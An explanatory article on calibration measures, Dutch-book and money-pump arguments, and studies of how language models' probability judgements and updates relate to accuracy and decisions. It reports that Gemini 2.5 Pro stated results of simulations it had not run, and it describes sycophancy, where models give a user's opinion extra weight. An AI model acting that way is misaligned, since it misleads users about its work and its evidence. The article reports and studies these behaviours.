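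In the researchers' simulations, SCDL estimates usually varied least. When they reversed the forecasts, so that high numbers meant a low chance, the cutoff error no longer tracked a user's losses. SCDL tracked them moderately well, and grouped ECE did better than either. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and proves that it is testable and actionable.

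Rounding doesn't suit the clinic, however. If the SCDL were 0.05, the grid points would be about three percentage points apart. About a third of the time, a correct forecast of 1% would become 3.1%, and the clinic would send the patient to hospital unnecessarily.

### The worst-off user may not exist

Because CDL takes the maximum over all users, it can reflect a real decision as poorly as ECE does. Suppose one assistant always makes the rain error described at the start (60% instead of 95%) and another always makes the heart attack error (1% instead of 3%). Only the heart attack error harmed anyone in those examples, but the CDL is 0.58 for the first assistant and 0.02 for the second. By this measure the rain error is 29 times as bad, an even larger ratio than the 17.5 that ECE gives.

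One reason is that the 0.58 is the loss of someone whose threshold is just above 60%, and the assistant may have no such user. Another is that putting everyone's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 makes a missed heart attack count as no worse than getting wet. An evaluator who knows the decision should therefore calculate the loss for that decision. One who knows only roughly who the users are can specify a set of them, as Zhao and colleagues do, or average over a plausible range of thresholds.

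### Calibrated but uninformative

Calibration measures compare each forecast with how often the event happened among all the cases that received that forecast. They leave out what a better forecaster could have gained by telling those cases apart. The table compares four forecasters in a place where half the days have a 20% chance of rain and half have an 80% chance. The excess Brier score is the part of the Brier score that comes from the forecaster's errors. The last column is for a user who gets a payoff of 1 for matching the weather and has a 50% threshold.

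| Forecasts on drier and wetter days | ECE | CDL | U-calibration error | Excess Brier score | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 55% and 80% | 0.175 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfect on all three calibration measures, but the forecasts are no more useful than a coin toss. Zhao and colleagues write that constant forecasts like this are easy to certify but "have no practical use". Constant forecasts also provide a trivial way to guarantee good calibration. One procedure that Rossellini and colleagues describe replaces a model that fails the calibration test with the base rate.

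Suppose half of the clinic's patients have a 1% risk of a heart attack and half have a 3% risk. An assistant that says 2% for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help the clinic choose whom to send to hospital. Whether the clinic sends everyone or no one, it loses 250 in payoff per 1,000 patients compared with using the correct probabilities, which is about as bad as five missed heart attacks. This assistant has the worst Brier score of the four, so an evaluator who reports calibration should also report a proper score or, if the decision is known, the payoff.

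## What incoherent beliefs cost

An evaluator needs to know outcomes to measure calibration, but not to find a contradiction between two probabilities. The classic betting arguments also show how much money a bettor could lose because of the contradiction, whatever the outcome.

### A loss whatever the weather

Suppose an assistant makes the mistake in the earlier example, giving both rain and no rain tomorrow a 60% chance. Someone who trusts both figures will pay up to 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and up to 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets collects £1.20 and pays out £1. A set of bets like this, on which one side is certain to lose money overall, is called a *Dutch book*. If the assistant had said 40% for each, the bookmaker could have bought both tickets for 80p and collected £1.

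The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It rests on a theorem that if someone's betting prices break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that prices that obey the axioms never allow such a set, given some limits on which bets count.

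The true chance of rain doesn't affect the buyer's total, but it does affect the decision loss, because someone who knew the true chance would buy only the tickets worth more than 60p.

| True chance of rain | Average result on rain ticket | Average result on dry ticket | Both | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10p | −10p | −20p | 20p |
| 80% | +20p | −40p | −20p | 40p |
| 100% | +40p | −60p | −20p | 60p |

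The decision loss is never less than 20p, so an evaluator can put a lower limit on it without any weather records.

Most people don't bet on the weather, but the contradiction can still affect their decisions. The first answer implies a 60% chance of rain and the second a 40% chance. A commuter whose threshold for taking an umbrella is a 50% chance of rain takes one after asking whether it will rain, and leaves it at home after asking whether it will stay dry. One of those choices must be wrong, unless the true chance is exactly 50%. A commuter with a threshold of 30% or 70% makes the same choice either way.

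### What a Dutch book needs

The first premise is that people's probabilities set the prices at which they will buy or sell bets. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, notes that this ties beliefs to preferences, which don't clearly belong to the theory of knowledge. The argument also assumes that someone who finds each bet fair will accept all of them together.

Above all, an opponent must spot the inconsistency and pick the right side. If the bookmaker bought the two rain tickets at 60p each, the person with the contradictory beliefs would make 20p for certain. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". He answers this apparent objection to the original argument by pointing out that people should also accept bets that are better than fair. Someone who coherently gives rain and dry weather 50% each can then make a sure gain too, if a bookmaker sells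 both tickets at 40p each. So incoherence exposes people to sure losses without giving them sure gains that coherent people can't get.

Someone who faces a bookmaker can refuse to bet. The Encyclopedia entry links incoherence closely to actual loss only when people have to bet and the bookmaker is trying to win and plays well. The bookmaker may also need rare knowledge. For example, 50% may be a sensible estimate that a theorem is true for someone who has no proof of it. If the theorem is true, that estimate exposes them to a sure loss, but only a bookmaker with a proof would know which side to take.

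Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, another founder of the argument, regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. On that view, someone who pays £1.20 for tickets that are certain to return £1 is valuing the same thing in two ways, which is a fault even if no bookmaker ever exploits it. This supports scoring errors by norms, but to justify scoring them by consequences, one has to show that somebody loses something.

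Bookmakers can also exploit mistakes in updating. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the barometer will fall tonight, and a 50% chance of rain if it does. But if it does fall, the forecaster will raise the chance of rain to 60%. A bookmaker who knows this makes up to three bets, with the same numbers as an example in Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*:

- The forecaster pays 2p for a ticket that pays 10p if the barometer falls.
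- The bookmaker pays the forecaster 50p for a £1 rain ticket, and gets the money back if the barometer doesn't fall.
- If the barometer falls, the forecaster buys an identical rain ticket from the bookmaker for 60p.

If the barometer stays up, the forecaster loses the 2p. If it falls, the forecaster gains 8p on the first bet and loses a total of 10p on the other two, whether or not it rains. The sure loss of 2p is the 10p error in updating multiplied by the 20% chance that the barometer falls. To set this up, the bookmaker has to know beforehand how the forecaster will misread the barometer.

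### Going round in circles

Preferences can be incoherent too. Thorstad's *Accuracy and Coherence* describes a buyer choosing between three cars. The buyer compares them first on price, ignoring differences under $1,000, and then on safety, ignoring differences of one star or less.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating (stars) | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

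A car buyer prefers A to B and B to C because the first car in each pair is safer, but prefers C to A because C is $1,200 cheaper. Suppose a dealer takes back any car at full price and charges $10 for each exchange. The buyer starts with C, exchanges it for B, then for A, then for C again, and ends up with the same car and $30 less. A series of trades that a dealer can repeat for profit in this way is called a *money pump*.

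The dealer has to know about the circle and offer the cars in the right order. The buyer has to judge each exchange separately, without becoming suspicious when C is offered again.

### Degrees of incoherence

Doubling the value of every ticket doubles the bettor's loss without making the beliefs any more contradictory. In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) therefore divide the guaranteed loss by the amount staked. Dividing by the incoherent person's own stake gives the rate of loss, and dividing by the opponent's stake gives the rate of profit. In the rain example, the tickets could pay £2, of which the buyer stakes £1.20 and the bookmaker 80p. The guaranteed loss is 20p, so the rate of loss is 20/120, or one sixth, and the rate of profit is 20/80, or one quarter.

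These measures can disagree about which beliefs are worse. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen. One person gives them chances of 50%, 50% and 50%, and another gives them 60%, 70% and 20%, so both sets add up to 150%. A bookmaker sells either person a ticket on each outcome that pays £1 if it happens, at the price that person considers fair. The bookmaker collects £1.50 and pays out £1, making 50p for certain, a third of what each side stakes.

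Against the second person, the bookmaker can get a higher rate of profit by leaving out the 20% outcome. The other two tickets together cost £1.30 and pay at most £1, so the sure gain falls to 30p. But the bookmaker now stakes only 70p, so the rate of profit rises to 3/7. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) gives the same figure for this case. The highest rate of loss is still one third for both people.

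Someone whose probabilities are already incoherent may have to give another one. De Bona and Staffel (2021) point out in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that the standard rule for updating isn't defined for such a person. Schervish and colleagues found a way to add a probability without making the incoherence worse. Suppose someone gives a ball from an urn a 20% chance of being red, 30% green and 30% blue, although there are no other colours. Asked how likely green is if the ball isn't red, they can use the ordinary formula, 30/(30 + 30), and say 50%. This doesn't increase the rate of profit, and neither does any other answer from 37.5% to 62.5%.

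De Bona and Staffel also argue for *approximate coherence*, the view that people who can't be fully coherent should still get as close as they can. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* summarises Staffel's main result, which is that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some small move towards coherence is certain to make the set more accurate and less open to Dutch books.

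In the rain example, moving both figures from 60% to 55% halves the bookmaker's profit to 10p, and moving them to 50% removes it. The sum of the squared errors falls from 0.52 to 0.505 and then to 0.50, whether it rains or not.

However, the guarantee applies to the two figures together, and a user may rely on only one. If the true chance of rain is 90%, moving the rain figure from 60% to 50% makes it less accurate, although the improvement in the dry figure more than makes up for this. A commuter who asks only about rain and takes an umbrella when the chance is above 55% would have taken one before the correction but not after.

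### Looking for the losses

Psychologists and economists have often assumed that incoherence costs people money. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the literature for evidence of this in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016). They found 107 articles on money pumps or Dutch books and circular preferences, but none showed a person repeatedly losing money this way.

In a *preference reversal*, a person chooses one bet but puts a higher price on another. In a classic experiment, one bet offered a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The other offered an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. The bets are worth almost the same on average, at $3.86 and $3.85. Many people preferred to play the first but asked a higher price for the second.

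A trader can profit from someone who prefers the safer bet but prices it at $3 and the riskier one at $5. The trader sells them the riskier bet for $5, gives them the safer bet in exchange for it, and then buys the safer bet back for $3. The person is $2 poorer and has no bet. Economists call such risk-free trading *arbitrage*.

Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, only four tested whether people lost money this way. In one, 33% of choices were reversals at first. The rate halved after three rounds of arbitrage and was below 5% after the ninth. In another, all but two of 54 participants stopped making reversals after three rounds. In a third, reversals fell from 55 to one after three trades. In the fourth, reversals remained as common as before, but each cost 39% less on average.

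Arkes and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that incoherence is costly, or that people would fail to learn to avoid it if it were. Their conclusion about learning has better support than their conclusion about cost. People in the four studies lost money at first, and they seem to have learned from the losses. In a different experiment with real money but no arbitrage, reversals were as common after six rounds as at the start.

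The 107 articles are weaker evidence than the number suggests, since a study that never tries to money-pump people can't show whether they would lose money that way. Arkes and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for costs doesn't show there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or found none and been unable to publish. To check for missed studies, Arkes and colleagues asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples. They received ten suggestions and thought only one worth a closer look. In that study, people divided imaginary bets as if two things together could be more likely than one of them alone.

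Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, repeats the warning about missing evidence but still finds the absence striking. He would limit the axioms to "small worlds", such as lotteries, where people know every possible outcome. Outside them, he expects that breaking the axioms will rarely stop people from reaching their goals. That may be right for everyday life, but experiments in which people learn from repeated losses don't show it, because people may face some decisions, such as whether to have surgery, only once.

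### Are coherent people more accurate?

If someone's judgements are incoherent, at least one of them must be wrong. For example, if someone gives both rain and dry weather a 60% chance, the two errors must add up to at least 20 percentage points. But coherent judgements can all be wrong too. Arkes and colleagues give the example of a person who is 99% sure that HIV doesn't cause AIDS and coherently gives a 1% chance that it does. A similar belief in the South African government delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who is 99.9% sure that HIV does cause AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it doesn't is incoherent, but would have made the right decision.

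Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, looked for a link between consistency and accuracy among 133 men at a conference, nearly all economists. They told the men that 5% of men in their fifties without symptoms test positive on a first PSA test, which screens for prostate cancer, and that 2.5% have the disease. They then asked how likely cancer is after a positive test, and how likely a positive test is if a man has cancer. Since twice as many men test positive as have cancer, the first answer should be half the second, however accurate the test is.

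They measured accuracy with two other questions, about an American man's lifetime chances of being diagnosed with prostate cancer and of dying from it. The published figures were 17.7% and 2.8%. Among the 125 men with usable answers, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was practically zero (−0.04). The 24 men whose answers were perfectly consistent were typically wrong about the lifetime risks by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 2.5 for the rest, though that difference could be chance. Consistency also made no detectable difference to whether a man had taken the test. Men who said a doctor had influenced them were 27 percentage points more likely to have taken it, other things being equal.

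This is only modest evidence that incoherence is harmless. A man can give one answer that is half of another without knowing anything about prostate cancer, so the consistency questions and the accuracy questions tested different abilities. The study was large enough to detect a correlation of one third but could have missed a weaker one. It also could not measure decision loss, because the right choice about a PSA test depends on how each man feels about the possible outcomes.

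Other researchers have found a link between coherence and accuracy. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) argues that several early studies that found no link were too small. Those studies also let opposite errors cancel out when measuring coherence, but not when measuring accuracy. The paper also notes that "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% in a large forecasting tournament, are more coherent than other forecasters. In its analysis, giving more weight to more coherent people could improve a group's average judgement. But coherence on one task was of limited use in predicting accuracy on another, which fits the PSA result.

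Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, also found that more coherent people tend to be more accurate. They suggest that people estimate a probability by recalling a few cases, and that those who recall more cases are both more coherent and more accurate. If so, coherence can be a sign of careful thinking without causing accuracy, and training people only to give coherent answers might not make those answers more accurate.

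### When better judgement is less coherent

The car buyer who fell for the money pump has a fairly sensible method, which includes ignoring small price differences. This leads to better choices, but it also makes circular preferences possible. A buyer who always took the cheapest automatic car would be perfectly coherent, but would turn down a much safer car to save a dollar. Thorstad argues that people with limited time and attention often face this trade-off between coherence and good choices.

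That seems to conflict with Staffel's result that a move towards coherence can always improve accuracy. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* resolves the conflict by separating beliefs from the methods that produce them. Adjusting a finished set of beliefs can make it both more coherent and more accurate. But a method that reliably produces coherent beliefs may have to be simpler or less flexible, and so less accurate. The paper gives examples of this but doesn't measure how often it happens.

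Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, in *The Bayesian Sampler*, describe another way in which better judgement can be less coherent. They propose that people who estimate a probability from a few cases adjust it, because small samples tend to give extreme answers. Suppose a fan remembers two wins, a draw and a defeat. The fan adds one imaginary case for and one against each result, so the estimates become 3/6 for a win, 2/6 for a draw and 2/6 for a defeat. Each adjustment is a reasonable precaution against reading too much into four matches, but the three estimates are incoherent because they add up to 117%.

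### Trading with an AI system

None of these experiments involved AI systems, so any conclusion about AI systems must be inferred from the arguments' premises. The participants could learn from their losses, and in ordinary life people can also walk away. An AI system that sets prices, places bets or negotiates might do neither.

Finding an inconsistency is probably easier too. An opponent can put the same question to a system in hundreds of wordings, and one with a copy of the model can do so in private before trading. The opponent could also use the copy to learn how the model responds to new evidence, which the bookmaker in the barometer example needed to know. If the answers vary at random and each is a binding price, the opponent can buy at the lowest and sell at the highest.

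The largest difference between people and models may be in learning. People in the arbitrage experiments mostly stopped making reversals within three to nine rounds. A model that keeps no record of earlier conversations would make the hundredth bad trade as readily as the first. If it valued two £1 tickets on opposite outcomes at 50.5p each and paid that price, it would lose a penny on every pair, or £1,000 if it bought 100,000 pairs before its operator checked the accounts. A memory of past trades or earlier checks by the operator would limit the loss.

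An opponent also removes the protection of the flat maximum. The opponent offers only prices at which the system's error changes its choice, so the loss is proportional to the error, not to its square as it is across a spread of prices.

The operator can make the system harder to exploit by removing one of the premises. Schervish and colleagues allow a trader to have different prices for buying and selling. If the system in the rain example buys tickets only at 10p below its own valuation, it pays 50p for each and can't lose on the pair, but it also turns down some good bets. Limiting the total stake or letting the system refuse trades would also help.

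Removing every contradiction is much harder. Arkes and colleagues calculate that a person with 3,000 beliefs would have to compare 4,498,500 pairs. At one second per pair, this would take about 156 eight-hour days, not the more than six years they state. A computer could compare the pairs quickly, but it would miss contradictions that only appear among three or more beliefs. For example, if exactly one of three things will happen and a system gives each a 50% chance, no two of the figures conflict, but together they add up to 150%. An opponent needs only one such combination, so the operator has to look for all of them.

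Many AI systems only give advice, so nobody can exploit their contradictions to take money from them directly. Researchers already test language models for contradictions, but counting them doesn't measure the harm they do, which depends on whether a user's threshold for acting lies between the conflicting answers. Suppose an assistant tells the clinic that a patient has a 1% chance of a heart attack but, when a nurse words the question differently, gives a 97% chance of not having one, which implies a 3% risk. The answers differ by only two percentage points, but the clinic sends patients to hospital when the risk is above 2%, so whether this patient goes depends on how the nurse asked.

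## Updating errors in language models and their effect on results

The clinic's assistant gave two answers that implied different risks, which mattered because the clinic's threshold lay between them. Researchers have often tested language models for contradictions like this, and for failures to change a probability by the right amount when new evidence comes in. Nearly all these tests measure how far a model's answers are from a norm. Fewer check whether breaking the norm leads to worse forecasts or worse task results, and their findings conflict.

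### One error, two thresholds

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 logins to a company's network are by intruders and the rest are by employees. A detector flags 90% of intruder logins and 10% of employee logins, so it flags 18 intruder logins and 98 employee logins. The chance that a flagged login came from an intruder is 18 out of 116, or about 16%. An assistant that ignores the base rate treats intruder and employee logins as equally common and calculates 90%.

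The company responds to a flag by asking for a second password. Asking an employee for it loses 1 unit and letting an intruder through loses 19, so the company should ask when the probability of an intruder is above 5%. Both 16% and 90% are above that threshold, so the error doesn't change the decision.

Another company has no second password and can only lock the account. It loses 19 units if it locks out an employee, the same as if it lets an intruder through, so the threshold is 50%. Acting on the assistant's 90% estimate, the company locks all 116 accounts and loses 1,862 units. It would have lost 342 by leaving them open. The same error of 74 percentage points therefore causes a decision loss of 1,520 units per 1,000 logins.

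Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, compared 1,084 of Llama-3.1-70B's estimates of an opponent's poker hand with calculated probabilities, and found that the model severely neglected base rates. Its estimates were also slightly closer to the probabilities implied by the cards alone than to those implied by the cards and the opponent's bets together. These results measure how far the estimates were from the calculated probabilities, but how many chips such errors would lose depends on the bets.

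### Contradictions as a sign of poor forecasts

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, showed early on that models' probabilities often break the rules of probability in the same ways as people's. Because they compared a model's answers with one another, their results can't show whether incoherent answers are also less accurate.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, on events in mid-2024 that happened after the models' training data ended. The forecasters also answered logically related questions, which allowed ten kinds of consistency check. The paper measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster, under betting rules based on the logarithmic score.

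A forecaster failed a check if its probabilities were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%. By this standard, o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check more than half the time.

The table shows how closely some of the checks tracked forecasting accuracy. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger contradictions tended to have worse Brier scores.

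| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The chance of A equals its average over whether B happens | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison: error rate on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

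The combined checks did only a little better than the knowledge test. Paleka and colleagues accept that part of the correlation comes from better models being both more consistent and more accurate. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* finds that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely, which supports this explanation.

The size of a contradiction, measured this way, also predicts decision loss poorly. The check has a limit of 0.01, so an assistant that gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain fails with a score of 0.041. The clinic's assistant, which gave a 1% chance of a heart attack and a 97% chance of none, passes with a score of about 0.005.

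Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a closer link with accuracy. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed share and asked about 14 overlapping outcomes for the next day, each in a separate session. The largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by this profit gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score (correlation 0.91).

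The guaranteed profit also equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the probability that has to change most. Because the true probabilities are coherent, at least one of the model's 14 answers must be wrong by at least that much. This amount averages 20 percentage points for Mistral Small 3.2, which is enough to cross many thresholds. It averages only 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B, though that model's actual errors could be far larger.

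The models' Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. One reason is that the worst contradiction determines the profit, while the Brier score averages over all the answers. Andrews and Sarkar could tell which model was more coherent in 101 of 105 pairs, but could tell which was more accurate in only 32. Coherence may therefore be an efficient way to rank models, but the ranking doesn't measure how much anyone would lose by using the worse one. The profits were hypothetical, and the study didn't test decisions based on the forecasts.

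A model's coherence also depends on how people use it. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' answers to questions about future events. They usually found Dutch books in more than half of the cases when they asked related questions in separate chats. When they asked the questions in a single chat, they found them in 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one case out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

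This part of the study didn't test whether contradictions predicted worse forecasts. But contradictions were common between separate chats, so two nurses who ask about the same patient in separate chats could get conflicting answers, and a test in one chat would mostly miss the problem.

### Removing the contradictions

If contradictions make forecasts worse, removing them should improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini. For each question, their program asked the model related questions, found the coherent set of answers that a trader would use to bet against the model, and reported that set's answer to the original question.

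The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass several checks by answering 50% to every question.

This is consistent with the proof that some move towards coherence always improves accuracy, because the proof is about the accuracy of a whole set of answers and the experiment scored only one of them.

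Training for accuracy does seem to improve coherence. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced its contradictions on Paleka and colleagues' checks. The two results suggest that coherence is more a by-product of good forecasting than a cause of it, though both come from few models.

### Predictable changes of belief

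Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. A rational agent's current probability is the average of the probabilities it might hold after seeing the next piece of evidence, so it can't be used to predict which way the probability will move. This is called the *martingale property*, and the table's check that averages over whether B happens is a version of it.

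He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the property to test models that reason in steps. They recorded the probability before each step, b, and the change that followed, Δb, and fitted a straight line across many questions:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b

The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a rational agent. A positive slope means higher probabilities tend to rise relative to lower ones, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. For example, if the score is 0.10 and a probability of 50% stays the same, a probability of 80% rises to 83% on average and one of 20% falls to 17%.

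They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question. Instead of asking each model for its probabilities, they had a second model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and judge how likely each answer was. These are the average scores when the models reasoned step by step:

| Questions | Average score | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of real events | 0.037 | Higher scores went with worse Brier scores |
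| Whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.086 | None shown |
| Opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | No right answers to compare with |

The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, none of the scores was clearly different from zero.

On forecasts, a score of zero went with a Brier score just below the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%, and a score of 0.04 went with one slightly above it. The comparison is therefore between forecasters that were barely better than that baseline and forecasters that were worse. He et al. still found a link between the two scores after allowing for differences between models and prompts. But no experiment changed entrenchment while keeping everything else the same, so the claim that entrenchment itself harms accuracy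 is plausible but unproved.

The score can mislead in two ways. A model that ignored all evidence would never change its probabilities, so it would get a perfect score of zero. Beliefs can also move predictably because they are improving. Suppose a model starts like the earlier hedging forecaster, with a 40% chance of rain on days when the true chance is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. If its reasoning then leads it to the correct probabilities, its Martingale Score is 2, far higher than any in the study. The score correctly indicates an error, but the error was in the first answers, and the reasoning fixed it.

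As with other errors, the harm depends on the decision threshold. If the correct probability is 8%, a score of 0.10 centred on 50% lowers it to 3.8%, which flips a decision at a 5% threshold. At a 50% threshold, it never flips a decision, because it never moves a probability across 50%.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) studied a related failure, in which a model's probabilities drift as it reads its own earlier answers to a multiple-choice question. Its methods reduced the drift without sacrificing accuracy, which is a weaker result than improving accuracy.

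### Overreaction in the laboratory

He and colleagues mainly tested how models respond to their own reasoning. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, respond to new data. The models chose a few experiments in each of ten rounds, trying to find the best protein, chemical reaction or material. The researchers looked up each result in one of seven existing datasets. As in the earlier study, another model estimated the probabilities from the written reasoning.

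This time the slope was negative. The models overreacted to each new batch of results, so high probabilities tended to fall back afterwards. This happened with every model, even when the prompt disguised the chemistry as a choice among things like cars and trees.

Errors in measuring the probabilities can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model's probability stays at 50%, but the judge reads it as 60% in one round. The next reading will probably be lower, just as it would probably be higher after a reading of 40%. These reversals make a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact.

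Akke and colleagues simulated a rational agent with about as much measurement error as in their study, and its Martingale Score was −0.035. They corrected for this error by using the reading from the previous round, whose error is unrelated to later errors. The simulated agent's score then rose to 0.002, close to the correct value of zero, but the real models still overreacted. This kind of measurement error lowers scores, so it can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

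In the same study, no way of running the models clearly beat the average of the standard statistical methods across all seven datasets, although the models beat the best of these methods on two datasets. The main results don't show whether the models that overreacted more also found worse candidates, so overreaction may not explain the mediocre performance.

Akke and colleagues considered another fault more important. The models kept choosing experiments similar to those already in the prompt, even when their own reasoning said they should explore. In one test, the researchers removed the past results from the prompt and let the models learn from them only through a statistical tool. The models then explored more widely, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this improved the models' results. Staying close to past experiments may even help when the best candidates resemble ones that have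 already done well.

The models' choices largely matched the probabilities in their reasoning, but *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that consistent action doesn't require coherent beliefs. Akke and colleagues also note that an agent can do well while violating the martingale property, or do badly while satisfying it.

### When Bayes' rule helps

Filbry and colleagues found much clearer harm from updating errors. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave each model enough information to calculate how likely each result was for each class. Each model chose experiments, updated its probabilities and tried to identify a protein, as did a program that followed Bayes' rule.

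Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models' final probability for the right protein was more than 30 percentage points below the program's. The results were similar in a game of Twenty Questions about animals. Turning on reasoning in the three models that supported it reduced both the updating errors and the performance gap, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program in the protein task.

In a harder version, the probabilities were too complicated to work out exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but reported the results of simulations it hadn't run. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the program.

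This is good evidence that bad updating can make results worse, although reasoning may also have helped the models choose better experiments. But the gap in probability overstates the loss for some users. Even without reasoning, the newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. A scientist who needed only the most likely answer would have lost nothing in those cases.

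A finding in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with this. The paper measured the *information processing gap*, how far a model's updates depart from Bayes' rule. Some ways of getting a model to update its beliefs produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. These rules of thumb often led to better task results than exact Bayesian calculation.

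Chen and colleagues attribute this to errors in the probabilities the models started with. In the login example, suppose a model knows that 2% of logins are by intruders, but thinks the detector flags 1% of employees when it really flags 10%. Bayes' rule then gives a 65% chance that a flagged login is an intruder. A model with the same mistaken belief might instead follow a rule of thumb that most alarms are false, and say 20%. That is 45 points below the Bayesian answer but much closer to the true figure of 16%. If the account is locked only when the probability exceeds 50%, the rule of thumb leads to the correct decision to leave it open, while the Bayesian answer leads to locking it.

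The two studies are compatible. In the protein worlds, the prompt supplied the right numbers, so Bayes' rule gave the right answer. When a model has to supply its own numbers, following the rule exactly can carry errors in those numbers into the conclusion. An evaluator who finds a large departure from Bayes' rule needs to check the numbers before training the model to follow the rule more closely.

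Better handling of evidence doesn't always lead to better predictions. *BayesBench* (Samanta et al., 2026) tested seven models and found that larger ones were better at accumulating evidence and inferring the hidden structure behind it, but not reliably better at predicting the outcome.

### When the user has an opinion

A model may also change its estimate because a user has stated a view. This can be reasonable, since the user may know something the model doesn't. It becomes *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement, when the model gives the view extra weight because it is the user's.

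Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separated the two by comparing the effect of a user's opinion with the effect of the same opinion from a named third person. They asked six models how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was acceptable in a particular country. The table shows how the models' average shifts would change an estimate of 50%.

| Model | If a third person thinks the answer is yes | If the user thinks so |
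|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |

Every model gave the user's opinion more weight than a third person's. But most of GPT-4o mini's shift would have happened whoever held the opinion, so a test without the third person would have greatly overstated its sycophancy.

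Atwell and colleagues also asked each model for the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule, and compared the model's final estimate with the one calculated from the rule. The user's opinion usually increased the error if the model had already moved too far in the user's direction, and usually reduced it, by accident, if the model hadn't moved far enough. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the typical error rose by 0.03 in the first case and fell by 0.09 in the second, but hardly changed overall.

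The study compared each model's updated estimates with what the model should have concluded from its own probabilities. It didn't test whether sycophancy made those estimates less accurate, and the datasets had no known outcomes for them. In one experiment, the researchers corrected the models' starting probabilities to match known outcomes, and the Bayesian error rose. It fell only when they also adjusted the later estimates. Training a small model to give more Bayesian answers also reduced the error, which was again measured against the model's own probabilities.

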